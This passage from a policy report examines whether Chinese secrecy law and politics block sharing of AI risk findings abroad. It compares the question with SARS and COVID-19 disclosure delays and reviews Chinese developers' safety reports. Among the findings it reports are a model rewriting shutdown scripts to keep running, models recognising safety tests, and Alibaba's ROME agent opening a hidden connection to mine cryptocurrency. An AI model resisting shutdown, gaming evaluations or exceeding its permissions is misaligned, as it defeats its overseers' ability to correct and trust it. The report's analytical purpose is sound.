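The strategic reading better explains the choice of targets, since most governments would try to protect oil reserves, military aircraft and a leading AI company. It also explains some of the restraint. In October 2026, a month after news of the CAC investigation, a state-linked account announced that DeepSeek had completed registration and could release its models abroad. Officials would hardly have publicized this if they had wanted to discourage all contact with foreigners.

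The Alibaba Cloud case fits the strategic explanation least well, because the company's report to the maintainers helped Chinese users as much as anyone else. The ministry may have wanted time to study the flaw before foreigners knew about it, or it may only have wanted companies to respect its authority. Either way, a disclosure that does China no harm can still annoy an agency that expected to be told first.

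Unpredictable enforcement probably deters some disclosure, though not all, because a person deciding whether to send a warning has to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the likely one. If an engineer believes there is a one in a thousand chance of eight years in prison, and no personal benefit from sending the warning, keeping quiet is the easy choice. John Kamm, Dui Hua's director, expected the Xue verdict to send "very real shivers" through foreign businesses. IHS nevertheless stayed in China, so the effect in that case may have been larger on individuals than on companies.

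How much each reading matters depends on the information. In Case A, a short warning that a model gives help with pathogens takes nothing of commercial value out of China, and judging by past cases, officials have little reason to pursue it. A working method for breaking into industrial networks is different because it has obvious strategic value. In Case B, the danger comes mainly from what the agent's users typed. In Case C, the laboratory's staff are in the weakest position. They do work for a ministry, as Han did for a state-owned company, and could not plausibly claim they didn't know the results were sensitive.

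The company in Case A also has to decide whom to tell first. If it tells the regulator first, officials have time to classify the finding or advise against sending it. If it tells the UK AI Security Institute first, it repeats what Alibaba Cloud did in the Log4j case. Notifying both on the same day would address the ministry's complaint in that case without asking for permission that the law does not clearly require. Officials might still resent having no chance to object, which matters to a company that depends on them for its next model approval.

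## What happened to outbreak information in SARS and COVID-19

Chinese officials have a long history of delaying warnings about disease, though there is no public record of them blocking a warning about an AI model. Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) in 2002 and COVID-19 in 2019 both began as an unexplained pneumonia, and in both outbreaks some doctors and scientists recognised the danger before the government would discuss it. Secrecy law caused some of the delay, but less than many accounts suggest.

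### SARS, November 2002 to April 2003

The first known SARS patient fell ill in Foshan, a city in Guangdong province, in mid-November 2002. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), an American workshop report, experts from the health ministry and the province investigated cases in Zhongshan, another Guangdong city, and reported to the provincial health bureau on 27 January 2003. Their report was marked "top secret", so only the bureau's top officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, which most staff missed because they were on holiday for Chinese New Year.

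The marking also kept Guangdong from discussing the report with other provinces or with Hong Kong, where the disease soon spread and then travelled abroad. When a military hospital in Beijing admitted northern China's first case on 2 March, its doctors knew very little about the illness.

The report may not have been formally a state secret. Time says the envelope was marked "neibu" and translates this as "top secret", but *neibu* means "internal", a label for material outside the state secrets system. Time also says the provincial leadership had a commercial motive for its news blackout, which was to protect spending on food and travel over the holiday.

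The public relied on rumour, and people in the city of Heyuan were already panic-buying medicine in early January. *The Impacts on Health, Society, and Economy of SARS and H7N9 Outbreaks* attributes the spread of such rumours to the lack of trustworthy official information. On 8 February, text messages about a "deadly flu" reached mobile phones in Guangzhou. Three days later, provincial officials held press conferences and reported 305 cases. But on 23 February, after newspapers began to question the government's handling of the outbreak, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the coverage. The blackout lasted through the annual session of the National People's Congress in March, at which a new government took office.

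The health ministry told the World Health Organization (WHO) about the outbreak around 7 February, before the Guangdong press conferences, but shared little more until April. WHO experts who came to China in late March waited eight days for permission to visit Guangdong. Beijing city officials hid the number of cases from the party leadership as well as from the public. The army ran 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures from the ministry until mid-April.

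In early April 2003, the health minister told reporters that SARS was under control. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital, emailed two television stations to accuse the minister of lying. Neither followed it up, but Time published the accusation on 9 April. Jiang's colleagues had counted at least seven deaths and 106 cases in Beijing, while the ministry had reported four deaths and 19 cases, according to PBS NewsHour's *China Accused of Concealing Extent of SARS Spread* (2003).

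On 17 April the party's top leaders warned officials against covering up cases, and three days later they removed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing. By the end of May the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials. SARS eventually killed 774 people among 8,098 probable cases in 26 countries, according to WHO figures in *HIV/AIDS, SARS, and COVID-19*.

### What the health secrecy rule covered

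A 1996 Chinese rule, translated in Human Rights in China's *State Secrets*, classified two kinds of outbreak information at the middle level of secrecy until the health ministry authorised their release: case numbers for Class A diseases, then plague and cholera, and large outbreaks of viral hepatitis and haemorrhagic fever. It did not cover an unknown pneumonia. The rule is narrower than the Institute of Medicine volume's statement that Chinese rules made any outbreak of infectious disease a state secret until the ministry announced it. Chinese officials told the United Nations Development Programme that the 1996 rule had lost its force in 2001.

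A Guangdong health official nevertheless told Hong Kong in 2003 that the law required information about infectious diseases to be classified. The official may have misread the rule, relied on another that outsiders had not seen, or used the law as an excuse. In any case, Hong Kong did not get the information. An AI company could face the same problem if an official believes that a secrecy list covers its finding, because the company can't check the list.

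CECC's *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003) is more cautious about the law, concluding only that it could be read to cover parts of the epidemic. It puts more weight on fear. In August 2002 the authorities detained the AIDS activist Wan Yanhai for almost a month for publishing a government report on the spread of HIV through contaminated blood in Henan province. The commission thinks that many people in Guangdong who knew about SARS kept quiet with this case in mind. That is plausible, but the commission offers no testimony from anyone who did so.

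Two legal obstacles outside state secrets law would have slowed Guangdong down even if nobody had marked the report secret. Article 23 of the 1989 infectious disease law barred provinces from publicising an epidemic until the health ministry authorised them, and atypical pneumonia was not on the list of diseases that local officials had to report.

Scientific doubt also played a large part. The January report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious, so an official who opened it at once would still have underestimated the danger. On 18 February, after examining two samples, the chief virologist of the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. Other Chinese laboratories might have corrected the mistake sooner, but only China CDC could legally hold virus samples, and researchers from elsewhere came back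 from Guangdong without any.

### Reforms after SARS

China's reforms made it harder for local officials to hide an outbreak from Beijing. Emergency regulations of May 2003 required officials to report truthfully and on time, and a new online system let hospitals report suspected cases directly to China CDC and the health ministry. The ministry's reporting rules forbid anyone to conceal, delay or falsify an outbreak report, or to tell others to do so. The National People's Congress' *Law on the Prevention and Control of Infectious Diseases* (2004) let provinces publish regular figures, but during an outbreak it made the ministry responsible for informing the public and allowed it to authorise provinces to do so.

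The public gained less. CECC's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* argues that the purpose was to send information up to the central authorities and to control how the press used it. In April 2003 Xinhua, the state news agency, dismissed two editors for publishing a document about SARS. The police investigated 107 cases of people spreading "rumours" about the disease by phone or internet.

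When a suspected new SARS patient appeared in Guangzhou that December, the ministry met WHO officials daily and received a foreign laboratory expert. Yet in early January officials detained and questioned journalists from the newspaper that had first reported the new cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *SARS, Avian Flu, and Other Challenges* (2004). The government could be open with an international body and still punish people at home for revealing the same event. An AI incident channel could work the same way, with officials exchanging messages promptly while engineers are not free to speak.

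In August 2005 the civil affairs ministry and the secrecy administration changed the law on secrets by removing natural-disaster death tolls from the list of state secrets, according to Human Rights in China. A ministry and the secrecy administration could remove AI incident records from a sector's secrets list in the same way, if any list includes them.

### The 24-hour duty to notify WHO

The International Health Regulations, which WHO's member states revised in 2005 and which took effect in June 2007, bind China and almost every other country. They work in four steps:

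1. The national authorities assess a report of an urgent event within 48 hours.
2. They ask whether its health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread across borders, and whether it may lead to limits on travel or trade. Two positive answers make the event notifiable. A few diseases, including SARS and any new subtype of human influenza, are always notifiable.
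3. They notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, and then keep sending details such as laboratory results and numbers of cases and deaths.
4. If WHO hears of an event from another source, it can ask the government to verify it, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply.

The duty falls on governments, and a doctor or laboratory gains no right to contact WHO directly. The regulations set no fines, and the 2005 text did not expressly require anyone to share virus samples or genome sequences. A government can't lawfully refuse a WHO request by citing its own secrecy rules, which is the regulations' main strength. Their main weakness is that the deadline for notifying WHO starts to run only once national officials have assessed the event, so local officials can delay it by withholding information.

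### H7N9 influenza in 2013

China shared data quickly during its first outbreak of H7N9, a bird flu virus new to humans. China CDC identified the virus at the end of March 2013. On 31 March the government notified WHO of three human infections, and Chinese scientists put the genome sequences in an international database the same day. By mid-April they had published a detailed paper and sent virus samples to laboratories abroad.

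The first known patient had died on 4 March, almost four weeks before the announcement, but most of that gap seems to have been the time it took to recognise an unfamiliar virus. Disclosure was still much faster than it had been for H5N1, an earlier bird flu. In 2006 eight Chinese researchers revealed in a medical journal that a man in Beijing, whose death in November 2003 officials had attributed to SARS, had died of H5N1. His death came two years before mainland China reported any human case of H5N1.

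The main difference between H7N9 and the early days of SARS was probably preparation. A new influenza subtype was automatically notifiable, so no official had to decide whether it was serious enough to report. Influenza laboratories in many countries already exchanged samples and sequences, and the database had rules to protect contributors' credit. The political stakes were also lower because H7N9 rarely passed from person to person, and a prompt announcement let the new leadership show it had learned from SARS. China had the State Secrets Law during both outbreaks, so the law alone can't explain why officials shared data in 2013 but withheld it in 2003.

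### COVID-19: the warnings and the genome

In late December 2019 doctors in Wuhan sent samples from patients with an unusual pneumonia to commercial laboratories. By 27 December one of these, Vision Medicals, had decoded most of the genome of a new virus closely resembling the one behind SARS and had told Wuhan officials, according to an Associated Press story on CBS News. On 30 December the city's health commission alerted hospitals in an internal notice and told them not to release treatment information without permission. That evening Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned former classmates in a private chat group. On 3 January police made him sign a reprimand for spreading false statements, citing public order law rather than secrecy law. Li died of COVID-19 in February, and a central government inquiry later found the reprimand improper.

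Wuhan publicly announced 27 cases on 31 December. WHO learned of them from the announcement and the next day asked China to verify them. China sent details on 3 January, so it missed the 24-hour limit for replying unless it had sent an earlier reply.

The same day, the National Health Commission, which had replaced the health ministry, issued its own notice on samples and research. CBS News describes the notice as confidential and reports that it forbade laboratories to publish about the virus without authorisation. It also told laboratories without the right qualifications to hand over or destroy their samples. A commission official later defended this instruction as a biosafety measure. An order that Guangdong's health commission issued that month gives this explanation some support, because it cites the notice by title, beside a biosafety guide, among the rules for handling samples. But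 biosafety can't explain a ban on publishing a genome, because a published genome is only text.

Three government laboratories had fully sequenced the new coronavirus by 3 January 2020, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced ‘Considerable Frustration’ With China’s Delays*, and one of them, at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, had finished on 2 January. On 11 January a team under the Shanghai virologist Zhang Yongzhen published its own sequence on a website for virologists, through a colleague in Australia. The Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020) reports that the government laboratories released their sequences only after that. On 12 January the Shanghai authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification".

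The timing makes the closure look like a punishment, but officials gave no public reason. A later Associated Press investigation, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), found that as early as 6 January health officials in Beijing had closed the laboratory of a scientist who sequenced the virus, and that they had barred other researchers from working with that scientist. Nobody had published a sequence by then, so publication can't have been the reason for that earlier closure.

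The Associated Press's *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020) attributes the genome delay mostly to strict information controls and competition within the public health system. Scientific doubt was a weak excuse by 3 January, because three laboratories had independent results to compare. No public evidence shows that officials classified the genome as a state secret, and an administrative order was enough to keep several well-equipped laboratories from releasing it for eight days.

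### COVID-19: contagion, papers and missing data

The delay in confirming that the virus spread between people had more to do with doubt. Wuhan reported no new cases for much of early January, partly because its criteria for confirming a case were narrow, and the lack of new cases made it look as if the virus did not spread easily between people. On 14 January the head of the health commission told provincial officials in a closed teleconference that the situation was grave. *China Confronts COVID 19* (2021), a collection of Associated Press investigations, describes how the government ordered preparations while playing down the danger in public. The government confirmed human-to-human spread on 20 January.

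*How should the law respond to emerging infectious diseases* explains that local governments tend to pass good news upwards and hold back bad news when they are unsure what they are dealing with, because superiors may see a report as an attempt to shift responsibility. They withheld bad news even though the post-SARS system let hospitals report directly. Before the pandemic, the national legislature had already found weak frontline disease control and poor coordination between departments during an inspection (Yang, 2026).

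Controls on publication continued after the first emergency. A notice of 24 February 2020 from China CDC's virus institute required staff to get approval from higher authorities before publishing any paper under the institute's name. Important results from emergency research projects also needed approval from a national biotechnology centre before scientists could publish them in journals or the media. The notice told researchers to submit their data promptly to national data centres, so they had to share data quickly within the state but wait for approval before sharing results outside it.

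In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), an international advisory group could not determine how the pandemic began. According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, WHO's director-general said that despite repeated requests, China had not supplied hundreds of viral sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and biosafety conditions of the city's laboratories. Other governments had also withheld their intelligence reports on the origins from WHO.

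The missing data show that officials can withhold information for years after the medical emergency has passed, when the remaining question is who was to blame. That doesn't mean China is hiding a laboratory accident. Most of the published evidence points to an animal source, according to a Nature comment by 23 of the group's original members, reproduced in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID’s origins*.

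The independent panel that WHO convened at its members' request reported in May 2021 that doctors in Wuhan had spotted the new disease quickly, but that formal notification and the declaration of an international emergency took far too long. The panel thought WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January instead of 30 January. It proposed that WHO be allowed to publish information about outbreaks without the consent of the government concerned.

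### What caused each delay

The table rates the importance of four causes. The ratings are rough judgements, and the causes overlap. For example, a local official worried about promotion may cite the secrets law to avoid an awkward question.

| Delay | Secrecy law | Local or institutional incentives | Scientific doubt | Political control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guangdong report unopened for three days, January 2003 | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
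| No public warning in Guangdong until 11 February 2003 | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| News blackout, 23 February to early April 2003 | Weak | Some | Some | Strong |
| Hidden cases in Beijing, March and April 2003 | Weak | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| COVID-19 genome, 3 to 11 January 2020 | Weak | Some | Weak | Strong |
| Spread between people, 14 to 20 January 2020 | Weak | Some | Strong | Strong |
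| Early patient and laboratory data, still missing in June 2025 | Unclear | Some | Weak | Strong |

The shortest delay was the only one clearly caused mainly by secrecy markings. The law probably mattered more indirectly than the table shows, because it made people feel safer staying silent than taking the risk of speaking. But repealing it would not have ended the March 2003 blackout or led to the genome's release in January 2020.

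Officials exercised political control over outbreak information through instructions they could write in a day, and an agency could do the same with AI. The State Secrets Law does not seem to stop a private developer from sending a short warning abroad, but a confidential notice could require every laboratory in the country to get approval before discussing a particular capability. A company that had concluded it could lawfully send a warning might receive such a notice within days, and it could not easily challenge the notice or show it to the foreign institute awaiting an answer.

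### How far the comparison with AI holds

Outbreaks and AI emergencies are most alike in how information moves inside the Chinese state. In both, a few specialists learn something alarming before anyone is sure what it means, and the people who can authorise a warning depend on them to explain it. Bad news threatens the local economy in an outbreak and a company's product launch in an AI emergency. Both also involve national prestige, which makes foreign accusations damaging. The 2024 Associated Press investigation found that infighting in China and international finger-pointing helped freeze research into the origins of COVID-19. Public accusations between American and Chinese AI companies could similarly freeze the sharing of safety data.

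The comparison with AI is weaker on detection. An outbreak produces patients, some of whom travel. Hong Kong had its own SARS cases within weeks, and Jiang could compare the official count with what doctors saw on the wards. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model produces no patients, so if the company says nothing, a foreign government may have no sign of a problem. WHO's power to request verification would be useless without such a sign.

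China had a treaty duty to notify WHO in January 2020, with a deadline and a named recipient, and the information still came late. No comparable global treaty obliges a government to report what an AI company has found in its own tests, so political control can delay that information more easily. H7N9 is the more hopeful precedent, because agreed categories and practised exchanges seem to have helped as much as the formal duty. For AI, this would mean deciding in advance that certain results, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, must always be reported.

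Once the coronavirus genome was public, foreign scientists no longer needed Chinese permission to work on it, and WHO published a Berlin laboratory's test protocol two days later. Foreigners can likewise test a Chinese AI model themselves once its weights are public. They can do more with weights than virologists could with a genome sequence, because they have the whole system rather than a description of it. But they can run these tests only after release, and the tests can't reveal what the company knew beforehand or how a model that it kept private behaves.

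Officials also have a better reason for secrecy about AI than they had in the epidemics. A detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker, whereas the number of pneumonia cases in Wuhan did not help anyone spread the disease. The epidemics are therefore a good guide to how China might treat a bare warning or an incident count, but a poor guide to how it should treat a full test method.

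### The three cases beside the epidemics

The private company in Case A most resembles Vision Medicals, which found the new virus through its own commercial work and told local officials. A week later, a national notice restricted what laboratories could publish. The company in Case A could face a similar order, which is a further reason for it to notify its regulator and the UK AI Security Institute on the same day. However, Zhang's experience suggests that a laboratory can suffer for publishing first even when the world benefits.

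Case B is closest to an ordinary outbreak, because the damage is abroad and the victims have their own evidence. The servers' owner can start repairs without Chinese help, just as foreign doctors could treat patients without records from Wuhan. Finding the cause is harder because the logs that show how the agent got in are in China, as the early patient data were, and officials may become less willing to release them once foreign police start asking who was responsible.

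In Case C, the state-backed laboratory's report to a ministry could follow the same path as the Guangdong report of January 2003. A restrictive marking might keep the report from other agencies that need it, and the ministry might wait for a politically convenient moment. Yet in February 2003 the health ministry told WHO about SARS before Guangdong told its own residents. A ministry that wants to keep an AI finding out of the Chinese press may still be willing to share it with the US government in confidence.

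## What Chinese developers have told foreign audiences about risk

Chinese developers have published some unflattering safety results in English for only a small share of their models, apparently without penalty. Outsiders can't see what companies withhold, so this public record is the main evidence of whether Chinese law or something else keeps AI risk information from foreigners.

According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31, or 3.6%. Only nine of those had results at or before launch. Another 13 models apparently had some safety disclosure but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model, and the remaining 813 had no safety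 disclosure. The count probably includes many small models and minor variants, which may not each need a safety report, and it doesn't cover tests that companies ran in private.

### DeepSeek: from a journal paper to an outside evaluation

DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in the journal Nature in September 2025. It had tested whether the model gave harmful answers, how safe it was in different languages, and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. DeepSeek rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said an added filtering system improved it. It warned that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives. The model's weights had been public since January, so foreigners could already have discovered this danger. The tests mostly measured whether R1 would refuse harmful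 requests, and provided less evidence of how much it could help a skilled attacker.

In 2026 DeepSeek paid the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI to evaluate a newer model. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in English on 26 November, covers five areas:

| Area | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Helps users find and exploit vulnerabilities, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
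| Biology | Beats human baselines on some benchmarks and may help with laboratory troubleshooting |
| Chemistry | Has substantial knowledge, but less than the strongest models tested |
| Manipulation | Is worse at covert manipulation than its predecessor, but less inclined than other models to avoid persuasion on harmful topics |
| Loss of control | Rewrote shutdown scripts to stay running in 40% of relevant tests, or 12% with guardrails |

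Concordia judged the model less dangerous in all five areas than the best open and closed models. The model's safeguards were weaker, and determined jailbreak attempts lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails restored some of the lost points, but someone who downloads the weights can run the model without them.

The shutdown result is the most relevant to Chinese law because it closely resembles the finding in Case C. A Chinese company paid for the shutdown finding and another Chinese organisation published it openly, even though the scientific secrecy rules let officials classify findings that would damage the country's reputation. Evidence that a Chinese model sabotages its own shutdown might seem to qualify. The report is so recent that officials may still object. DeepSeek also had more freedom than the laboratory in Case C, because no ministry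 had commissioned the tests.

DeepSeek agreed the fee in advance and had no right to revise or veto the findings, which makes the evaluation more credible than a company's own report. But Concordia tested the model only through an API, so it did not examine the model's internal workings. The "0813" in the model's name suggests a version from August, in which case the results came more than three months too late to serve as a warning before release.

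The 40% figure may also be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in ordinary use, because Concordia often saw signs that the model recognised the shutdown test as a test. The research group Neo Research had already found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 could detect when they were being evaluated (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*). A developer can therefore publish an accurate score that still misleads foreign audiences about the risk.

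### Z.ai and the GLM-5.3 warning

The nearest real counterpart to Case A is a warning from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, in August 2026. The company announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, and had vetted security partners evaluate it before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

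Z.ai, a private Chinese company, publicly disclosed an offensive cyber capability before anyone could download the model. There are no reports that officials punished it for this. The case supports the view that sharing a short warning with scores is fairly safe, even on a subject that interests the military and the intelligence services. It is weaker evidence that sending a full test method would be safe.

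The warning was also good advertising. According to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), Zhipu said that GLM-5.3 had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key cybersecurity benchmark. Skill at finding software flaws attracts customers who want to fix them. If the finding in Case A concerned pathogens, the company would have much less to gain from announcing it, because hardly any legitimate customer would choose a chatbot for its help with pathogens.

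Z.ai released the weights after a two-week delay, so its precaution was temporary. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai's delay gave defenders some time to prepare, but a foreign institute that learned of the danger from the announcement would have had to work fast.

### Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax

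Alibaba has published one of the few accounts of an AI incident from a Chinese developer. Its technical report on an experimental agent called ROME describes how, during training, the agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the American nonprofit Future of Life Institute, were probably referring to this incident when they mentioned "agentic behaviors without permission" at Alibaba Cloud and credited the company with handling them properly. They also considered Alibaba more open than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

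The ROME account shows that a Chinese company can publicly describe a loss-of-control event, at least when the damage stays on its own computers. Case B is harder to disclose because the agent broke into other people's servers, and a detailed account could expose the company to claims from the victims and questions from foreign police.

Moonshot and MiniMax have disclosed less about risk, and much of what foreigners know about their models' risks comes from outsiders. Concordia reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had curbed the use of its Kimi model for cyber offence. MiniMax's stock-exchange notice the same month concerned its registration for open release. Exchange filings are unlikely to provide the missing risk information, since companies write them to inform investors about the business and may not expect a dangerous test result to affect the share price.

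### Public promises

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers including Zhipu and the French company Mistral promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Neither of the two had published one by June 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not sign the pledge.

A Chinese company could comply fully with the Seoul commitments without warning a foreign government. Signatories may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. They should still share these details with trusted actors, but those can include their home governments, which for Zhipu is the Chinese government.

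Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a separate set of AI safety commitments in December 2024 through a domestic industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangers and be more open about the models' limits. The commitments may have encouraged testing, but they do not create a channel for sharing risk information with anyone abroad.

The Future of Life Institute had independent experts grade nine companies in summer 2026, using evidence from before 3 June:

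| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | D- |

The grades came too early to reflect Z.ai's cyber warning or DeepSeek's outside evaluation. They also depend mainly on public information, so a company that tests carefully but discloses nothing can score as badly as one that doesn't test at all. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to what foreigners can learn from these companies, but it is less reliable as a measure of how safe they are.

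Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, also signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. No leader of the other eight companies had signed it. But Z.ai has disclosed less than its public positions would suggest. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that reviewers welcomed new information from Z.ai and xAI about how they assess risks, but found that companies' disclosures still neglected important risks.

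Publishing a safety framework does not commit a company to much either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies had promised only that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development. A Chinese company could copy the typical Western framework without committing to warn anyone.

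### What Chinese institutes publish

Chinese research institutes are more open than the companies about how they test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the framework it wrote with Concordia to assess models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that no model should cross. It found that none of the models it tested had crossed a red line. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a public evaluation system covering hundreds of benchmarks.

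The laboratory even publishes ways to measure hacking ability. With two Chinese partners, it created PACEbench, which requires a model to move through several computers, combine exploits and get past real defences. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that some of the seven leading models tested managed simple attacks on a single vulnerability, but performance fell sharply on networks of several machines, and no model got past a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyberattacks, and this finding also made the results less sensitive to publish.

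The laboratory's openness does not replace disclosure by the companies. Asia Society found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so competitors might hesitate to share unreleased models with it.

Concordia's monitoring platform compares models over time. According to *10 key insights*, which presents the platform's first findings, the highest risk scores for new models rose within a year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Risk stayed low for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, while it peaked early and then declined for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models.

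The 2026 results were more worrying. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety had stagnated. In August it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia had launched a new version of the platform in July, so part of the increase may reflect changes in how it measures risk.

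### CAICT's tests of coding models

In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published test results close to the findings in Case C. It had tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable". Concordia AI reports that people without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of advanced prompt attacks and resisted only 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

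A state-backed body thus published the combined weaknesses of several leading Chinese companies' models. This suggests that, although data can become secret when aggregated under the rules, officials do not treat every such comparison as secret, at least when it consists of ratings and percentages. A collection of the prompts that produced the attack code would be more sensitive.

CAICT had an easier decision than the ministry in Case C because the models were already open and foreigners could run similar tests. CAICT's report also does not discuss chemical, biological or nuclear risks, and it gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority on the grounds that it is unlikely in the near term. It is hard to know whether CAICT would publish as freely about a biological danger in an unreleased model.

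The 2026 testing round was more formal. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies could register their models, and CAICT planned to test them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. A company that registers knows before the test that the results may become public, so registration deals with the lack of consent that complicates Case C. However, it may lead companies to enter only the models they expect to do well.

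### Foreign tests of open models

Foreign governments can test open Chinese models without asking their developers. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

Such tests come only after release and may miss unusual behaviour. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns in a joint report that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The committee has a political interest in making Chinese models look risky, but the technical point applies to any model that recognises tests.

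### What is common and what is missing

Test scores and benchmarks are the easiest information to find, and incident records are among the hardest:

| Information | Chinese developers and institutes | Developers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores | Published for a few company models; institutes add more | Detailed for leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; little from Mistral |
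| Test methods | Institutes publish benchmarks; companies disclose little about elicitation | The three leaders describe elicitation; xAI's is weak |
| Findings before release | Z.ai's warning before the GLM-5.3 weights came out; otherwise rare | More common at the leaders, but outside testing sometimes follows internal use |
| Incident records | Alibaba's ROME account; no regular reports | Regular misuse reports from OpenAI and Anthropic; none found from xAI or Mistral |

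The Future of Life Institute's separate indicator for serious-incident reporting lists only legal duties for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, and no voluntary commitments or reports. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to remove unlawful content, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rules on "deep synthesis", which cover deepfakes and similar content, contain a comparable duty. Both sets of rules mainly concern illegal content, and the reports go to Chinese officials.

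The American companies' practices also vary. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although it regularly publishes accounts of how criminals and state-linked groups misuse its models. Google DeepMind says only that it "aims" to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. Anthropic has procedures for reporting to the authorities under California and European law.

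Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but did not say who had shared what. Almost nothing about such private exchanges is published, so the public record probably understates what developers tell each other, in China as well as in the United States.

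In at least one private exchange, a Concordia delegation visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in October 2026 and briefed technical staff and other employees, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). Concordia does not develop frontier models, so a briefing from its staff is less sensitive than one from DeepSeek's engineers about their own unpublished results.

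### Why Chinese developers disclose so little

Legal limits do not seem to be the main obstacle to sharing risk information. If they were, companies would withhold what the law protects and publish the rest. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have not published safety frameworks, whistleblowing policies or detailed descriptions of how their models should behave, although such documents need not contain any secret or controlled technology. But they have allowed or arranged the publication of hacking scores and a shutdown test, which are much closer to what officials might want to protect.

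Officials have also tolerated a far larger disclosure, the release of the models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open distribution of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that Beijing did not consider the risk unacceptable. It would be odd for a government to let foreigners download a model but forbid its developer from publishing the model's safety score. This argument applies only to released models, and the law could still deter developers from disclosing information about unreleased ones.

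Mistral, a European company outside the reach of China's secrecy laws, received the same D- for information sharing as DeepSeek. This shows that a company can share this little without such a law, though Chinese law may still affect DeepSeek.

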